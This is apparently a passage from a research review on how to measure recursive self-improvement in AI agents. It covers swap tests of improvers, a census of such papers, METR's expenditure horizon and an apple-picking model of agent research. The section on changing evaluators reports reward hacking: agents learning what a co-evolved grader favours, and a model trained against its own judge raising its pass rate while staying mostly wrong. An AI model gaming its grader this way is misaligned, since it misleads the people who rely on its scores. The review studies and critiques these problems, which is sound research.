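*MetaRSI / RSI2* reports a positive result from a swap test. Its system, MetaRSI, runs in rounds called terms, in which a scheduler decides when to create training data, edit the harness or train the weights. After each term, a meta agent reads the term's record and rewrites the scheduler's instructions. The meta agent never changes. The model under improvement, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, fills all these roles, so the gains can't come from guidance by a stronger model.

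After the first term, the researchers made two copies of the improved system. The original improver worked on one copy and the rewritten improver on the other, with the same limits on tokens, GPU-hours, time, candidates and tests. The rewritten improver raised the average score on the sealed tasks of four benchmarks by 7.2 points, compared with 4.9 for the original.

| Benchmark | Extra gain with the rewritten improver |
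|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 1.6 points |
| SWE-bench Pro | 1.7 points |
| GPQA Diamond, 100 hard questions | 2.6 points |
| AIME 2025 and 2026 | 3.3 points |

The rewritten improver did better on all four benchmarks when averaged over five runs, which is considerably better evidence than a rising score. But the differences are small in absolute terms. The AIME set has 60 problems, so 3.3 points is about two problems per run.

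The test used one starting system, and the meta agent had just read the full record of how that system came about. The rewritten instructions may therefore suit this system and these benchmarks better than others. Running both improvers on a different model would show how much of the advantage remains.

MetaRSI also keeps the meta agent's budget separate from the budget for improving the system. The rewritten improver gained 47% more than the original in this term. If the rewrite cost more than 47% of a term's budget, and the original improver could have kept making gains at its usual rate with that money, spending it on the original would have produced a larger gain over a single term. The original would probably have had diminishing returns, so the true threshold is probably higher. The cost of the rewrite could also be spread over later terms if the new instructions remained useful.

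### AIDE²'s ignition test

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* describes a similar experiment, called an "ignition test". In AIDE²'s main run, Weco's human-engineered production agent did all the rewriting. The ignition test checked whether an agent discovered in that run could do the rewriting better.

Both arms of the experiment started from the agent produced by proposal 47 of the main run. In one arm, that agent also acted as the improver, and in the other, the production agent did. Each arm had three runs of 50 steps. The final grades averaged 0.780 with the proposal 47 agent as improver and 0.782 with the production agent.

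The discovered agent may have been faster. Its average grade reached roughly its final level after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the production agent. If the difference is real, the discovered agent needs about half as many proposals to get nearly the same result. But the runs varied too much to establish this with only three per arm. Weco calls the test inconclusive and says only that the discovered agent was not obviously worse at the job.

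Even a clear result would not have settled whether AIDE² had become better at improving itself, because the comparison was with the production agent, which isn't part of the sequence of discovered agents. A tie with the production agent could still mean a large gain over the original AIDE² agent, which Weco did not test as an improver. The final grades also came from the tasks used to select the agents, so differences in those grades could partly reflect luck in selection. To rule that out, Weco would have had to test all six final agents on its held-out benchmarks.

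### One search per data point

Adequate swap tests are expensive because each search yields only one final score. If the final scores of repeated searches have standard deviation $\sigma$, and the true difference between the improvers is $\delta$, a standard approximation for the number of searches per improver is

$$n \approx \frac{16\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

With this many searches, a test has an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The table is based on an assumed standard deviation of 3 points and two prices from earlier sections, $22,000 for a Darwin Gödel Machine run on SWE-bench and $150 for one of SIFT's searches on Polyglot.

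| True difference | Searches per improver | Both improvers at $22,000 per search | Both improvers at $150 per search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 6 | $264,000 | $1,800 |
| 2 points | 36 | $1.6 million | $10,800 |
| 1 point | 144 | $6.3 million | $43,200 |

With only three searches per improver, as in the ignition test, a researcher can reliably detect only differences of well over two standard deviations.

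Adding test tasks reduces only part of the variation. A search also depends on which ideas the improver happens to try, and on which candidates happen to score well and become the basis for later ones. Two searches with the same improver can therefore produce agents of different quality, even if the final test measures both perfectly, and averaging out that difference requires more searches.

Cheaper designs measure slightly different things. Shorter searches favour improvers that find easy gains quickly, and a cheaper benchmark may require different skills from the expensive one. Running both improvers on each of several starting systems seems a better way to save money, because comparing the two results for each system removes the variation between systems.

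### How often researchers run a swap test

Chen and colleagues looked for these tests in arXiv preprints posted up to 17 October 2026 whose title or abstract mentions recursive self-improvement or a close variant. They found 173 records, more than half of them posted since the start of September. Of these, 114 were studies that ran an improvement loop, evaluated the result and claimed an improvement. The main results are based on the 90 of these studies in which the researchers described their own system as recursively self-improving.

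An AI assistant proposed the first set of codes from the full texts. A human coder independently coded a random sample of 30 studies. Chen and colleagues used the disagreements to clarify their rules, and recoded the affected items in all the studies. A third reader then settled the 177 disagreements without knowing who had assigned each code, siding with the human 174 times and with the assistant three times. By that standard, the assistant's first codes were right for 81% of items in the sample. No human individually checked most of the codes for the other studies, so the shares for general evaluation practices are approximate.

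The codes for tests of the improver are more reliable. A separate coder, who had not seen the earlier codes, assessed all 43 studies with a relevant claim or comparison, including some established work from outside the search. The two coders agreed on the type of comparison 81% of the time. Half of the 16 disagreements were only about whether a paper had stated that the budgets were equal, so even careful readers can find this hard to tell.

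Of the 90 studies, 26 claim a better improver.

| Main comparison | Studies |
|---|---|
| Earlier and later improver, same start, matched budget | 4 |
| Earlier and later improver, same start, no stated match | 3 |
| Changing improver against frozen improver | 7 |
| Another comparison involving the improver | 9 |
| None | 3 |

The four studies in the first row make up 15% of the 26, with a 95% interval of 6% to 34%. The proposed method did better in 22 of the 23 studies with some comparison. The exception is STOP, an early self-improving program and one of those four. Its rewritten improver helped when it used GPT-4, but not GPT-3.5 or Mixtral.

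The other three in that row are MetaRSI and the systems Sivia and MASS, all with positive results. The evidence from MASS is weaker because MASS uses one model as agent, evaluator and optimiser. Its scores from model judges rose, but its scores on two benchmarks that a computer can check stayed flat.

Expense partly explains the shortage. Repeated runs are also uncommon, with only 20 of the 90 studies testing the results of at least two full runs outside the development process. But the seven studies in the third row had already run both a changing improver and a frozen one, and some could probably have run a small swap test with the improvers they had saved.

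Budget-matched comparisons with another method are more common, appearing in 33 of the 90 studies (37%). Another 45 had a comparison in which the budgets were partly matched or merely comparable. The share of matched comparisons was nearly the same in the human-checked sample (34%), so coding errors probably don't affect this result much.

The census covers only what researchers reported in papers that use this label. In a comparison set of 20 established works, mostly from outside the search, eight claimed a better improver, and only STOP compared improvers from the same starting point on a matched budget.

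### Fifty candidates are not a budget

*Hyperagents* introduces a measure for an improver's skill, improvement@k or imp@k. An improver $M$ starts from a task agent $A$ and produces up to $k$ new agents $A_1, \dots, A_k$, which may be modifications of one another. If $s$ is the score, then

$$\text{imp@}k(M,A) = \max_{1\le i\le k} s(A_i) - s(A)$$

The improver stays fixed throughout, so it doesn't benefit from any changes it makes to itself. In the experiments, the best candidate is chosen using validation tasks and scored on separate test tasks.

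A limit on $k$ equalises the number of candidates but not the number of tokens used to write and test them. *Hyperagents* estimates that writing 100 modifications takes about 33 million tokens, or 0.33 million each. Testing one version takes 0.89 million tokens on 60 Polyglot tasks, but 0.11 million on 100 olympiad mathematics grading tasks. If writing a modification takes the same number of tokens in both domains, writing and testing 50 candidates takes about 61 million tokens on Polyglot and 22 million on mathematics grading.

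Token use can also differ between two improvers in the same domain. A candidate that fails all of the first ten grading tasks skips the other 90, so testing a bad improver's candidates takes fewer tokens. If all 50 of its candidates failed at this stage, a bad improver would use about 17 million tokens instead of 22 million.

The difference would be larger if the later improver read and wrote more for each change. At three times the usual 0.33 million tokens per modification, its 50 candidates would take about 55 million tokens. The bad improver could produce around 160 failed candidates with the same number of tokens. A swap test with equal $k$ would hide this difference, and so would one with equal tokens if the improvers used models with different prices.

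### A transferred improver and the task agent that came with it

The main experiment with imp@k tests whether skill at improving carries over to a new field. The system first evolved on two tasks, predicting whether a conference would accept a paper and writing reward functions for training a simulated robot. The researchers then gave the evolved agents a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. With 50 candidates, the evolved agents reached a median imp@50 of 0.630 over five runs, while the original agent scored 0.0.

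This comparison fails the census's strict rule because the researchers transferred the task agent along with the improver. Both starting task agents scored about zero on the new task, but they were different programs, and one may have been easier to improve. Chen and colleagues' example with systems A and B illustrates the same problem.

The November 2026 revision of *Hyperagents*, dated after the census's search ended, also reports what happened when the researchers transferred each part separately.

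| Transferred from earlier runs | imp@50 in each of the five runs | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.00, 0.01, 0.00, 0.00, 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Task agent only | 0.56, 0.10, 0.00, 0.00, 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Improver only | 0.66, 0.63, 0.57, 0.55, 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Both | 0.63, 0.63, 0.60, 0.54, 0.63 | 0.63 |

The first and third rows compare the original improver with the evolved ones from the same starting point. Every run with an evolved improver gained far more than any run with the original. Unequal token use could explain some of the difference, but probably not much. In the separate experiment on paper review, the original improver still had a median score of zero after 100 candidates.

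The second row shows why the strict rule is needed. In one run, the original improver gained 0.56 when given a different task agent, even though that agent had no apparent score advantage. Without the third row, nobody could have ruled out that the task agents caused most of the original result.

These figures mostly measure how well an improver repairs a broken agent. The original task agent scored zero because it didn't produce grades in the required format. Within 50 candidates, an evolved improver brought it almost to the level of a human-designed grader, which scores 0.67 on the same tasks. It is unclear whether the evolved improver would also beat the original improver at refining a good grader. In one run, it started from the human-designed grader and raised its score to 0.70 in 200 iterations, but there was no equivalent run with the original improver.

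The advantage also seems to shrink over longer runs in which both improvers may change. After 200 iterations, runs from the evolved agents reached a median of 0.64 and runs from the original agent reached 0.61, a difference that was not statistically significant. The head start may save a lot of money in a short project but very little in a long one, so a single value of $k$ can be misleading about how much better an improver is.

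### Changing the evaluator

All these comparisons require comparable scores for both generations, but some systems also change the tests or the model that grades their work. Suppose the first generation scores 60 with its original judge, and the second scores 70 with a new judge that scores everything 12 points higher. The original judge would have given the second generation 58, so the apparent gain per dollar is positive even though the system's work got worse.

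The Red Queen Gödel Machine deliberately changes its evaluators, evolving reviewers and graders alongside the agents whose papers and proofs they assess. Before a new grader replaces an old one, the system checks it against reference labels from humans or an objective test. Because these labels stay fixed, researchers can tell whether a later grader is more accurate than an earlier one.

But fixed labels don't make the agents' scores comparable. Two graders may agree with the labels equally often and still disagree about a new kind of proof. An agent that evolves alongside a grader may also learn what that grader scores highly. According to Chen and colleagues, the evolved prover beat a human-engineered baseline only when the judging panel included the system's own grader. Without that grader, the prover scored 4.03 and the baseline 4.08.

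Chen and colleagues express the error in a simple formula. Let $b$ be the number of points by which the judge used during the search overrates a system, and let $\lambda$ be the share of this bias that the final test has too. The final test then overstates the gain on average by

$$\lambda\,(b_{\text{final}} - b_{\text{start}})$$

If the search increases the overrating by 8 points and the final test shares half of the bias, 4 points of the measured gain are false. Adding more test tasks doesn't remove this error, because the final test is biased in the same way on all of them.

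A judge from another company may share the bias. In an experiment that Chen and colleagues cite, a model trained against its own judge raised its pass rate from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy stayed at only 20%. Judges from other model families also accepted many of the wrong answers.

In 14 of the 90 studies in the census, the system changed its own evaluator, rubric or tests, and eight of those studies reported no fixed external reference. The simplest protection is to save every generation's outputs and mark them all again with one evaluator that had no part in the search. This usually costs much less than running the generations again. The evaluator still needs to be sound, and is ideally an executable test or a human panel with known agreement.

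### What a claim of acceleration would need

Even a swap test that clearly favours the later improver doesn't show acceleration. As a rough model, let the gain from a fixed budget in generation $n$ be

$$g_n = q_n h_n$$

where $q_n$ is the improver's skill and $h_n$ is how much room for improvement the current system offers. A swap test compares values of $q$ by keeping $h$ the same. Progress speeds up only if $q$ rises faster than $h$ falls. If each improver is 20% better than the last but each system offers 30% less room, the gain falls by 16% per generation, since 1.2 × 0.7 = 0.84. Every swap test would favour the later improver while progress slowed down.

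A claim of acceleration should therefore specify whether the improver's skill or the system's progress is accelerating. A better system, or a single better improver, is not enough to establish either. To show that the improver's skill is accelerating, Chen and colleagues require repeated swap tests in which each new improver beats the last by a larger margin, over a stated number of generations and with the total cost included. The system's progress is accelerating only if the gain per unit of total cost rises from one generation to the next.

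Total cost has to include the cost of improving the improver. It has to be measured in constant prices, or a provider's discount could look like acceleration. It also has to include human help. In a robotics study in the census, people repaired the harness about twice for every skill change the system accepted. If they had made more repairs in each round, the system's progress could have sped up without any improvement in its own abilities.

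The series also has to be long and precise enough to distinguish growth from noise. Comparing four successive improvers from a common start gives only three steps from one improver to the next. Running six searches for each improver would cost about $528,000 at the Darwin Gödel Machine's price for 24 searches. Under the assumptions used above, this would reliably detect a 5-point difference between two improvers, but it would often miss a change in the size of the steps.

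MetaRSI's longer experiment comes closest to such a series. It ran for five terms with the same improvement budget in each, once with the original improver throughout and once with the improver rewritten after every term.

| Average gain in points | Original improver | Rewritten improver |
|---|---|---|
| Term 1 | 10.9 | 10.9 |
| Term 2 | 4.9 | 7.2 |
| Term 5 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| All five terms | 20.7 | 26.2 |

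The rewritten improver gained 2.3 points more than the original in term 2 but only 0.7 more in term 5, even though the ratio of their gains rose from 1.5 to 2. The two improvers started from the same system only in term 2, so the later terms, which compare a changing improver with a frozen one, can't isolate the improver's skill.

The gain per term fell on both paths, only partly because scores were approaching the maximum. Scores on the four benchmarks began at an average of 40%, and the better path was still 35 points below the maximum before its last term. It closed about 18% of the remaining gap in term 1, 15% in term 2 and 4% in term 5. In this experiment, rewriting the improver produced a higher improvement rate in each term than leaving it unchanged, but the rate still fell to about an eighth of its starting value.

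## Comparing AI spending with human spending on the same gains

A falling improvement rate is a reason to stop a search only if there is a cheaper way to get the next gain. For software, the usual alternative is to pay people. In July 2026, METR proposed a measure for this comparison called the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which an AI agent and a human make equal progress from the same starting point. The agent makes more progress on smaller budgets, and the human makes more on larger ones.

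METR tried the measure on agents that speed up another program but don't rewrite themselves. In this report's terms, each agent is an improver that never changes, so the test resembles a swap test in which the second improver is a human.

### Where the two curves cross

Let $s_A(x)$ be the improvement an agent makes with $x$ dollars and $s_H(x)$ the improvement a human makes with the same money. METR defines the expenditure horizon as

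$$x^* = \sup\{x \ge 0 : s_A(x) \ge s_H(x)\}$$

which is the highest budget at which the agent still matches the human. Take a human who needs $2,500 for every 1% of speed-up, and a hypothetical agent that finds gains quickly but can never find more than 2%:

$$s_H(x) = \frac{x}{2500} \qquad\qquad s_A(x) = 2\left(1-e^{-x/1000}\right)$$

With $1,000, the agent achieves a 1.3% gain and the human 0.4%. With $10,000, the agent's gain has levelled off at 2%, while the human's reaches 4%. Their gains are equal at about $4,965.

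Halving the agent's costs would raise the horizon only slightly, to just under $5,000, because the human catches up near the agent's 2% ceiling either way. This is odd for a measure of cost-effectiveness. METR also describes a "cost saving", which responds more. A sensible buyer would switch to the human once the next dollar buys more from the human than from the agent. In this example, the switch comes at about $1,600, when the agent has found 1.6%. The human would have needed $4,000 to find that much, so the agent saves about $2,400. Halving the agent's costs raises the saving to about $3,350. METR considers the saving closer to the agent's economic value, but harder to explain and estimate.

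If the agent instead kept finding 1% for every $1,000, it would be ahead at every budget and the horizon would have no finite value. Comparing costs at a fixed score would still work, and would show the agent to be 2.5 times cheaper.

The horizon becomes unstable even before that point. Suppose an agent gains its first 1% almost for free. If each further 1% costs $2,700, the human catches up at about $34,000 of spending, but if it costs $2,600, the human doesn't catch up until $65,000.

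### What people spent on a 1% speed-up

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public competition to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy in the shortest time on eight H100 GPUs. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors set 82 records and cut the time from about 45 minutes to under a minute and a half.

To price this work, METR interviewed two of the most active contributors about six of their records. They estimated that they spent 142 hours on those records, which gained 9.8% in total, or about 14 hours per 1%. METR also had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the effort from each record's code and discussion, which gave 10 hours per 1%. For the six records from the interviews, Claude's total was 37% below the contributors', so METR multiplied Claude's estimates by 1.58. This gives 16 hours per 1%, or $2,400 at $150 an hour, which METR rounds to $2,500.

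METR scaled one estimate to fit the other, so the two are not independent. The multiplier's 95% interval of 1.07 to 2.62, or about $1,600 to $3,900 per 1%, covers only some of the uncertainty. For one record, the contributor reported 40 hours, while the model's estimate was about seven.

The estimate also leaves out about 500 hours that one contributor spent over a year thinking about ideas and discussing them. Spread over that person's 18 records, this would add 28 hours to each, more than the 24-hour average for the six records in the interviews. The estimate also excludes the research in papers that contributors borrowed from. METR leaves out the humans' GPU costs too, although it counts the agents'. That matters less, since the two contributors spent about $300 on GPUs per record, compared with roughly $3,550 of labour.

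METR treats the human curve as a straight line because the cost of a 1% gain seems to have stayed about the same while the training time fell from 3 minutes to 1.5. METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range.

### Six agents with up to $10,000 each

METR ran six models as agents, starting from record 78, which had a training time of 85.56 seconds. Each agent could spend up to $10,000 over five days and had access to 32 GPUs.

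Experiments made up about 70–90% of the cost of most runs, so counting only tokens would have made the agents look more cost-effective than they were. METR thinks its harness was inefficient, because constant access to so many GPUs led the agents to run too many experiments. But it expects that cheaper experiments would change the horizons only slightly, for the same reason as in the example with the 2% ceiling.

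The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 came from luck, as in a null loop, and disappeared when METR measured the solutions again. To screen out such gains, METR did at least 40 reruns of every solution reported as an improvement. Gains of about 1.5% for Opus 4.8 and 1% for GPT-5.5 remained.

The horizons were zero for GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 and between $600 and $3,300 for the other four models. If Opus 4.8 used its whole $10,000, the run cost far more than the roughly $3,750 a human would have needed for the same gain.

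Some of the surviving gains were of little use. The speedrun's maintainer would have accepted changes worth roughly 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50% of GPT-5.5's, but the horizons include the rejected changes too. One rejected change froze part of the model once its loss came within about 0.001 of the target, which depends on the exact target. The maintainer liked GPT-5.5's faster way of loading training data, but described most of the agents' work as fiddling with settings.

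They also depend heavily on the price of human work:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% speed-up | Horizon, Opus 4.8 | Horizon, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

Lowering the assumed cost from $2,500 to $1,000 divides Opus 4.8's horizon by 27 and puts GPT-5.5 ahead. METR says the ranking is roughly preserved, which is fair for the two higher costs, but the dollar figures are hard to interpret without the assumed cost. The $14,400 figure is also above a run's spending limit, so it seems to rest on the assumption that Opus 4.8 would have found nothing further after $10,000.

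### Starting from another agent's work

If an agent beats a human with its first $1,000, running it again might be expected to double the gain. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, explain why it may not. They compare the agent to a robot that picks apples quickly but reaches only the lower branches, while a human picks more slowly from the whole tree. If $\lambda$ is the share of apples within the robot's reach, the share left on the tree is

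$$\lambda e^{-r_H x_H - r_A x_A} + (1-\lambda)e^{-r_H x_H}$$

where $x_H$ and $x_A$ are the amounts spent on humans and agents, and $r_H$ and $r_A$ are the rates at which they find apples.

Suppose a program has 100 possible improvements, of which an agent can find 40. Let $r_A$ be 1 per $1,000 and $r_H$ be 0.1 per $1,000. The agent finds about 25 improvements with its first $1,000, nine with its second and three with its third. A human working alone would find about ten, nine and eight with the same amounts. The agent's horizon is about $5,100.

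Earlier human work doesn't change this horizon. It removes the same proportion of easy and hard improvements, so the agent's and the human's later gains shrink by the same factor. Earlier work by agents removes only the improvements that agents can find, so it reduces the next agent's gains much more than the human's. The table shows what happens to a later agent that can find 50 of the original 100 improvements, at the same rate:

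| Agent | Starting point | Improvements within reach | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | No previous agent work | 40 of 100 | $5,100 |
| Later | No previous agent work | 50 of 100 | $6,900 |
| Earlier | After $3,000 of the earlier agent's work | 2 of 62 | $0 |
| Later | After $3,000 of the earlier agent's work | 12 of 62 | $1,700 |

If researchers test each agent on the newest version available at the time, they will report $5,100 for the earlier agent and $1,700 for the later one, even though the later agent is better. The same problem applies to successive generations of a self-modifying system, because each starts from its predecessors' work.

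Testing both agents from the same starting point ranks them correctly here, but the choice of starting point matters. If the test starts after the earlier agent has done $3,000 of work, the earlier agent looks useless and the later one doesn't. A later agent that was no better, but found different improvements, would have the same advantage. This may partly explain why the rewritten improver gained more in MetaRSI's swap test, which began with a system that the original improver had just spent a full term improving.

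The effect on METR's NanoGPT results is probably modest. In April, METR (2026) found four records in the speedrun's history that were credited jointly to a human and an AI agent, all before record 78. Cunningham and Shetty put two of them at about 1.2% and 0.9%.

Starting from an older record would avoid the agents' contributions, but the models might then use ideas from later records. In METR's trial runs from record 12, Opus 4.7 wrote that it would apply "known speedrun improvements" and did use such ideas. METR excluded these runs. It also asked the models about records after 78, and their answers showed no knowledge of them.

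### Evidence for and against a limited reach

The apple-picking model assumes that an agent's reach is fixed, that agents and humans each search at a constant rate, and that finding one improvement doesn't affect the chance of finding another. It also leaves out bottlenecks, such as a shortage of GPUs for experiments, and any help that agents give to humans.

Two results would count strongly against this model. The first is an agent starting from the result of an equally capable agent's long search and gaining as much as that agent did. The second is an agent continuing to gain steadily at very large budgets. METR's data are ambiguous on the second. METR describes the agents' curves as typically L-shaped, which fits the model, but also says that the gains of GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 grew roughly with the logarithm of spending into the thousands of dollars. An agent with a fixed reach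 should gain almost nothing from doubling its spending again once it has found nearly everything it can. Runs that end at $10,000 may be too short to show whether these agents would have stalled.

The four records credited to AI so far also can't show that agents have fewer deep ideas than humans. METR judged all four to be shallow or moderate, compared with human inventions such as the Muon optimizer, a training method that developers of much larger models later adopted. But most recent human records weren't deep either.

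Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes running Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 on a different track of the speedrun, where the aim is to use as few training steps as possible. After about 10,000 training runs and 14,000 GPU-hours, Opus reached 2,930 steps, compared with a human record of 2,990. When the agents had to propose new ideas instead of combining known ones, they found no improvement, and they needed new human records to keep progressing. This suggests that the agents have limited reach, which is an assumption of the apple-picking model. But in that model human discoveries only take improvements off the tree, whereas here they gave the agents new ones to find, an effect Cunningham and Shetty acknowledge leaving out. The experiment also involved about 100 human interventions, so it doesn't show what the agents would have done alone.

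Reach does seem to grow between generations of models. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* started 18 models from a baseline of 3,290 steps, without internet access, and measured how much of the distance to a human record claim of 2,600 they closed. Runs varied in length, and the best ones continued for longer. Within the first 24 hours, Claude Fable 5's best run closed 41% of the gap, compared with 36% for Opus 5, 16% for Opus 4.8 and 8% for GPT-5.5, calculated from the published step counts. None of the models produced a fundamentally new method. The results suggest that METR's horizons are out of date as a guide to the strongest agents, but the results aren't expenditure horizons, because the agents started well behind the human frontier and the experiment didn't price human work. METR's study did not include Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5, as The Decoder's *METR introduces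 a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become* points out.

Cunningham and Shetty also sketch a version of the model in which the robot grows taller as it picks apples, which is closer to a self-improving system. Progress then sustains itself only if each batch of improvements brings a larger batch within reach. If ten improvements make eight more available, and those eight make 6.4 more, the process stops after about 50 improvements in total. If ten make twelve more available, progress speeds up for as long as improvements stay that plentiful. They call this version a proof of concept, and nobody has measured how many improvements lie just beyond an agent's reach.

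### Teamwork, breakthroughs and training on the problem

The expenditure horizon covers only autonomous work, but much AI research combines people and agents. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports OpenAI's estimate that its median researcher spent $2,400 a day on coding agents in October 2026. At METR's assumed wage, an eight-hour day of human work costs half that. A researcher who directs agents well could achieve far more than either would alone, but using agents can also slow people down, as METR found in an earlier experiment. A low horizon therefore doesn't show that agents contribute little. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports METR's later estimate that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times.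 METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

The measure also works best when progress is fairly smooth. If a field advances through one breakthrough every few months, a handful of runs provides little information about either curve. Progress on the NanoGPT speedrun has been unusually smooth, with no record since January 2025 contributing more than 8%.

Developers may also have trained their models on the speedrun. OpenAI and Anthropic haven't said whether they did, and METR's test of what the models knew about later records can't rule it out. METR is inconsistent about the likely effect. In its list of limitations, it says such training would make the horizon too short, but in its criteria for choosing a problem, it says the training would overstate the agent's returns. Overstated returns seem more likely when the starting program doesn't already contain what the model learned, because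 practice on the problem would help the agent find those gains quickly. METR recommends measuring horizons on several hard problems, which would also show whether the ranking of the models holds outside NanoGPT.
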